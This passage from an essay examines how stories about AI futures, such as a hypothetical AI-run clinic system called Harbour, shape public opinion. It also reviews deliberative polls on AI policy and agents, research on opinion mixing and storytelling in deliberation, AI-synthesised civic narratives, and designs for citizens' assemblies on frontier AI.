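The second row shows that three quarters of the gap disappeared within a month. The remaining gap is probably real, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. With only 400 people in each group, the interval would have run from about −1 to 13, and the researcher couldn't have ruled out that the effect had vanished.

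The average of the two groups, about 50%, depends on which stories the researcher used, so it doesn't show the real level of support. Adding a second dark sketch with the same effect as the first would lower the average to 46%. The results also don't show which sketch changed people's minds. If 60% of people said yes after a plain description, the dark sketch would account for nearly all of the gap between the groups, and if 40% did, the hopeful one would.

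The totals also don't show how many individuals changed their answers. Support in the hopeful group fell from 620 people to 540, which could mean that 80 people switched from yes to no and no one else changed. It could also mean that 300 switched to no and 220 switched to yes, in which case many of them had no settled opinion, as Horowitz suspected of people who answer questions about weapons. The researcher can find out which happened by matching each person's two answers, and can compare the result with a group that answered twice without reading a story.

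The later answers are not necessarily better. People may have thought the matter over, or they may just have forgotten the story, including anything useful they learned from it. Nobody heard opposing reasons during the month, so neither row contains considered judgments.

Some of the original gap may also be a sensible response to different facts, because the council can overrule Harbour in the hopeful sketch but not in the dark one. To find out, the researcher could give two more groups altered versions of the dark sketch. Suppose support straight after reading is 40% in a version where the ambulance arrives in time, and 56% in a version where the council has the power to keep the ward open but closes it anyway. The power to overrule Harbour would then have raised support by 18 points, and the rescue by only 2, which could easily be chance. This would be good evidence that many people's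 support for AI-run clinics depends on whether someone can overrule the AI, but it wouldn't show how many extra deaths they would accept to keep that power.

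## Stories in organised public deliberation

A person who waits a month after reading the dark sketch of an AI future may still hear no opposing reasons, but a deliberative poll supplies them. James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University now runs some of its polls by video, on a platform described in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025).

Participants meet in groups of about ten and work through a list of proposals, which come with some initial arguments for and against. Software manages a queue of speakers, gives each of them 45 seconds at a time, prompts people who have stayed silent and intervenes when someone is uncivil. The group votes on whether it has discussed a proposal enough to move on, and it chooses two questions for a panel of experts. Participants and a control group both answer the questionnaire before and after, but the control group gets no briefing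 or discussion.

In a 2021 poll on climate and energy, 962 Americans deliberated and another 661 formed the control group. The deliberators' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more.

### Recent deliberations on AI

In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. The control groups had 273 members nationally and 67 in Colorado. If we compare only final answers, chance could produce a difference between deliberators and controls of up to about 0.18 SD nationally and 0.36 SD in Colorado. A shift of 0.24 SD, the average effect of a film in the pooled experiments,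 would therefore be distinguishable from chance in the national sample but not in the Colorado one.

A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, helped organise the forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During deliberation they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. People in both countries also preferred agents adapted to their culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they wanted agents to ask about their culture rather than infer it from a user's location or language.

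After an earlier forum on generative AI, participants viewed AI more favourably on some questions and less favourably on others. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several countries thought AI was much more beneficial than they had before. Fewer agreed that proactive agents are intrusive, but fewer also agreed that AI will make people feel less lonely. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, so some people may have tried it between the surveys held before and after the forum.

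Participants in these forums considered arguments, costs and benefits, and kinds of use, such as paying a bill or handling a medical task, but they weren't asked to judge a plot. The organisers also chose questions about products and laws that already exist or soon will, so a participant could say she wants an agent to ask before it spends her money without saying whether she wants a society in which agents run most businesses.

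### What changes people's minds

Average opinion can move because everyone drifted the same way or because some people reconsidered. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by measuring opinion mixing, which is how far people change places relative to each other. For every pair of participants, they checked whether the one who had been more favourable to a proposal still was afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.

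Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate AI-run clinics at 3, 5 and 8 out of 10. If all three ratings rise by one point, every pair keeps its order and tau is 1. If only Carla's rating changes, from 8 to 4, she falls below Ben but stays above Ana. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two forums run with Meta, one on virtual worlds in 2022 (6,342 deliberators in 32 countries) and one on generative AI in 2023 (1,529 in four countries). Deliberators mixed more than the control group on 97% of questions in the first forum and 93% in the second. The difference was consistent but small. In 2023 the median tau was 0.385 in the control group and 0.327 among deliberators, so about 69 of every 100 pairs kept their order without deliberation and about 66 with it.

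The researchers interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views, but conformity could also produce it. If Ben's group likes AI-run clinics and Carla's group dislikes them, the two could swap places just by following the majority in their groups. People would also change places more if they answered more carelessly the second time.

The control groups, who only answered the questions twice, moved closer together on nearly every question. Deliberators' answers spread further apart on 39% of questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Discussion did help some deliberators form a view, as "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among them in 2023 and hardly changed in the control group.

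Goyal and colleagues studied what happened inside the groups using transcripts from a 2021 event with 617 participants, held with 38 American colleges and universities. Topics included a wealth tax and electing the president by popular vote. An AI language model scored 6,232 statements on how far they supported a proposal, how well they justified the speaker's point and how much new material they added.

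Groups that spoke more favourably about a proposal moved towards it. An extra half point of average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a rise of 0.80 points on the ten-point opinion scale. Where justification scored one point higher, the rise was about 1.04 points. Novelty made no detectable difference. The pattern was similar among people who had said nothing about the proposal.

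Goyal and colleagues conclude that opinion change is related to people taking up well-reasoned arguments. But they told the model to score justification by whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A student who described her cousin's medical debts could score highly, while a careful argument without an example might not. The result is therefore at least as good evidence that anecdotes persuade people in deliberation as that well-reasoned arguments do. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study of 65 people in eight groups in which sharing personal experiences had a significant effect on opinion change.

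None of this shows cause and effect. If the briefing had already convinced most of a group, its members would both speak more favourably and end up more favourable, whatever anyone said. Looking only at silent members reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they read the same briefing.

### Pressure and framing

Critics of deliberation worry that groups pressure their members. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people who discuss an issue with like-minded people become more extreme. Deliberative polls assign people to groups at random, which makes like-minded groups less likely. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues examined small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or routine tendency for them to converge, become more extreme or adopt the views of their socially advantaged members. A confident speaker may still have swayed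 some of the groups.

The effect of briefing materials is harder to detect, because every deliberator in a poll usually reads the same ones. Academics and civil society organisations vetted the materials for the forum on AI agents, which should have caught errors and one-sided arguments. But a briefing can present each proposal fairly and still omit the most important one. A briefing on Harbour might compare three ways of inspecting the system without mentioning the option of keeping doctors in charge.

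Comparing deliberators with a control group shows only the effect of the whole event, so it can't reveal such framing. Organisers could instead randomly split participants into two groups, give each a briefing written by a different team, and see whether the groups reach the same conclusions.

Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberative polls as a standard for judging influence, partly because people can agree that a process is fair without agreeing on which way opinion should move. They also expect participants to change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse. The defence depends on this second claim, which a questionnaire that records only positions can't test. Organisers would have to ask participants for their reasons and then check, for instance, whether they keep their view after learning that one of those reasons is false.

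### Storytelling as a way to be heard

Some political theorists think deliberation needs more stories. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young argued that the usual norms of debate favour people who speak calmly, generally and in an orderly way, which often depends on education. Others may be allowed to take part but not be taken seriously, which she called internal exclusion. A story can tell listeners about a situation they have never been in, and can show why something matters to the speaker when the two sides share too few premises to argue from. Young accepted that stories can mislead, and proposed further discussion to expose the errors.

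In *Is Telling Stories Good for Democracy?* (2006), the sociologists Francesca Polletta and John Lee tested such claims on online discussions about rebuilding the World Trade Center site. They found that stories could get unpopular views heard, partly because listeners could interpret a story in several ways and so disagree without clashing directly. But participants seldom told stories when they thought the discussion was technical or about policy. If the same happens in deliberations on AI, a nurse may keep her experience to herself just when the group turns to the rules for inspecting clinics.

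People use stories for several purposes in these groups. *Listening to the City* (Black, 2008) studied discussions about the same site and distinguished stories that argued against other members, argued for a shared view, introduced the speaker or described a transformation. *Storytelling and Deliberative Play in the Oregon Citizens' Assembly Online Pilot* (Black, Wolfe and Han, 2023) examined an assembly of 36 people who told stories about a proposal to pay parents for educating their children at home. Members imagined the policy in force and explored what it would involve. The study found that this storytelling introduced uncertainty and helped the group resist settling the matter too soon. The stories seem to have encouraged scrutiny, contrary to what transportation theory would lead us to expect, though the analysis rests on examples from one assembly.

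Critics doubt that stories always help the less powerful. The political theorist John Dryzek accepts storytelling in deliberation only if it doesn't coerce anyone and connects the particular case to a general point. He warns that a group's norms can limit which stories its members feel able to tell. It is also hard to question a painful personal story without seeming to attack the person who told it, so listeners may not raise a valid objection, such as that the speaker's case is rare.

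Young's argument applies well to harms that AI has already caused. A man who lost his benefits to a faulty algorithm knows something that the officials who bought it may not. Her argument gives much less support to a story about 2041, because the teller is inventing the experience. An invented story also tends to represent the people its author chose to include, and those with the time and skill to write a detailed scenario are seldom the ones Young wanted heard.

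### Stories that AI assembles from real accounts

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that tried to bring many people's experiences into a public decision. An American school district with about 50,000 students was redrawing the boundaries that determine which school each child attends. The researchers used AI to turn 2,480 comments by residents into 124 short first-person stories, which they reviewed before publishing. Each story combined several people's accounts of one theme and linked to the original comments.

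They also ran an experiment with parents recruited online from around the country, and included 198 of them in the analysis. Each parent read two pairs of stories about redrawing school boundaries, with one story in each pair supporting the change and the other opposing it. The researchers randomly assigned parents to read stories made up mainly of experiences, mainly of opinions, of a mixture of the two, or of lightly edited comments.

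On a five-point scale, people who read about experiences rated their respect for the perspectives in the stories at 3.72 on average, compared with 3.29 among people who read opinions. For trust, the averages were 3.64 and 3.26. Changes in people's own positions did not differ significantly between the groups.

This result suggests that organisers can present opposing experiences in a balanced way and gain some respect between the sides without an obvious swing in opinion. Stories of experience may still change people's positions, though. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment would miss a difference of 0.24 SD nearly four times in five. Everyone also read both sides, so the effects of the two stories could have cancelled out. The experiment didn't test whether the extra respect makes people listen better to arguments.

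Some participants were upset to learn that AI had written the stories, especially those who had read about experiences, and a few felt scammed. Most of the 21 district residents the researchers interviewed were more accepting. They knew how many comments there were and liked that people had checked the AI's work. Still, one objected that the project had "just created an avatar parent". The links to real comments offered some protection against made-up content, but people opened them in only about 12% of visits to the website.

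The residents could also check the stories against their own lives. One thought a story felt authentic because she had heard the same thing before. In ratings on the website, how much people could relate to a story was closely correlated with how much they trusted it (r = 0.85). Several residents with strong views accepted the events in a story but rejected its lesson. One agreed that the problems were real but said that new boundaries wouldn't fix them.

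### A future that nobody can check

A reader of the dark sketch has no experience of 2041 to compare it with. If the sketch seems authentic, she may be comparing it with a film, so a familiar plot could seem more authentic than a better-supported one that is new to her. A personal story from a system like the As-If Machine would make the future feel closer, but she would still have no experience of it.

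People who deliberate about the distant future often draw on the past. In a small-group discussion in Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, one speaker liked the idea of putting AI into many hands but recalled that money was also meant for everyone and had ended up concentrated among a few. Others can examine this comparison by asking what caused money to concentrate and whether the same causes apply to AI. They can't examine an invented ending this way, because its only cause is the author's choice.

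People can deliberate about some long-term questions without a story. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people in 69 countries what part AI should play in public decisions, and let them vote on each other's reasons. Of the participants, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than humans, and 65.8% said the same about deciding the rules everyone lives under. A widely shared reason was that humans, unlike AI, have to live with the decision. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. As with the human doctor in the earlier survey, people can rate a machine's ability highly and still not want it in charge.

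The question assumed that AI was more accurate, so evidence of its accuracy should not by itself change these answers, though some respondents may not have accepted the assumption. Two thirds of respondents were under 35, so the percentages don't represent the world's population.

Organised deliberation on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) is still mostly a proposal. No deliberative poll on it seems to have used both a representative sample and a control group. Assemblies have so far addressed AI more broadly. In French-speaking Switzerland, for example, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, set out in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

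*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set how fast the most powerful systems advance. Landemore and Tang argue that rival companies and countries would each do better under a shared slowdown, but race because they don't trust the others to keep to it. They say independent evaluators could verify what each company is doing, but rivals also need a witness they all find credible. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) proposes an assembly chosen by lot, whose members would serve for at most two or three years. The campaign *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, whose interim secretariat is Connected by Data, calls for both community assemblies and global deliberation.

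The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised a problem for all such bodies. If deliberation changes the members' minds, many people outside will disagree with the result and may not feel that it represents them. Fishkin answers that the result shows what everyone would think under good conditions. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* goes further and suggests using automated moderation to let far more people deliberate. Stories make the problem worse, because an absorbing scenario that the public never saw might have changed the members' minds. Publishing every scenario and briefing would at least let outsiders judge what the members had read.

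### Designs for deliberating with stories

An assembly on long-term AI would probably need scenarios, because members need to picture a future to discuss it. The obvious precaution is to give them several. Britain's Government Office for Science combined six uncertainties in different ways to produce the five contrasting narratives in *AI Scenarios 2030*. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also has five, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against each.

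Reading several stories together can also affect judgment. Members who read five scenarios may treat each as having a 20% chance, though the writers chose them partly for variety. Four dark stories and one hopeful one could make disaster seem more likely than two dark, two hopeful and one dull story would. The British films about food and the experiment on school boundaries used contrasting stories, but every participant saw both sides, so neither study can show whether a pair distorts judgment less than a single story. An assembly could test this by giving some members one story at first and others a pair. It could run the tests for artefacts, such as changing only the ending, at the same time.

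Opposed sides could also write the stories. Harbour's owners might write about patients whose illnesses the machine caught early, while the nurses' union wrote about the ward. Each side could then list what the other had left out. Deliberative polls already do something similar with arguments, by having experts disagree in front of participants. The school project comes closest to doing this with stories. Real supporters and opponents supplied the material, but they didn't write the stories or respond to each other. No one appears to have tested the design on AI futures. Both sides would also have a reason to be dramatic, so organisers would have to commission a story about an uneventful future from somebody else.

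Stating likelihoods separately from the story has better support, though only indirectly. In the drone experiment, a sentence about the risk to civilians changed many people's choices, so people do use such information when they get it. But that sentence described a weapon's accuracy, and it didn't appear alongside an absorbing plot. For AI futures, the estimates are also disputed, and the forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved by years in both directions within 20 months. Organisers could show estimates from several forecasters who disagree, then ask members what they would want under each one, to see whether their views depend on who is right about the odds.

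A delay between story and vote would let fear or excitement fade, but some of the story's influence would probably remain, as it did on average in the experiments with delayed tests. A delay may work better if members spend it hearing objections, and some polls already spread discussion over as many as four sessions. No known experiment has varied the time between a story and a vote in a deliberation. An assembly could easily test this by having a random half of its members vote on the day they hear the story and everyone vote three weeks later.

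Finally, an assembly could make its decisions provisional and set a date to review them. This suits a subject in which the evidence changes quickly, and it fits Rawls's view that considered judgments stay open to revision. The forum on AI agents has a second round planned for 2026, with more companies, which could show whether people's views have changed. Nobody seems to have tested whether a review date weakens a story's influence. A review date could also make members less careful if they assume someone will correct their mistakes later.

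A review also helps only if the decision can still be reversed. Suppose the council lets Harbour run the clinics for two years and then votes again. If by then the council has dismissed the staff who could check the system and the doctors have moved away, it can no longer choose freely. To keep that choice open, the council would have to keep paying inspectors and some doctors throughout the trial, even if Harbour never made a mistake.
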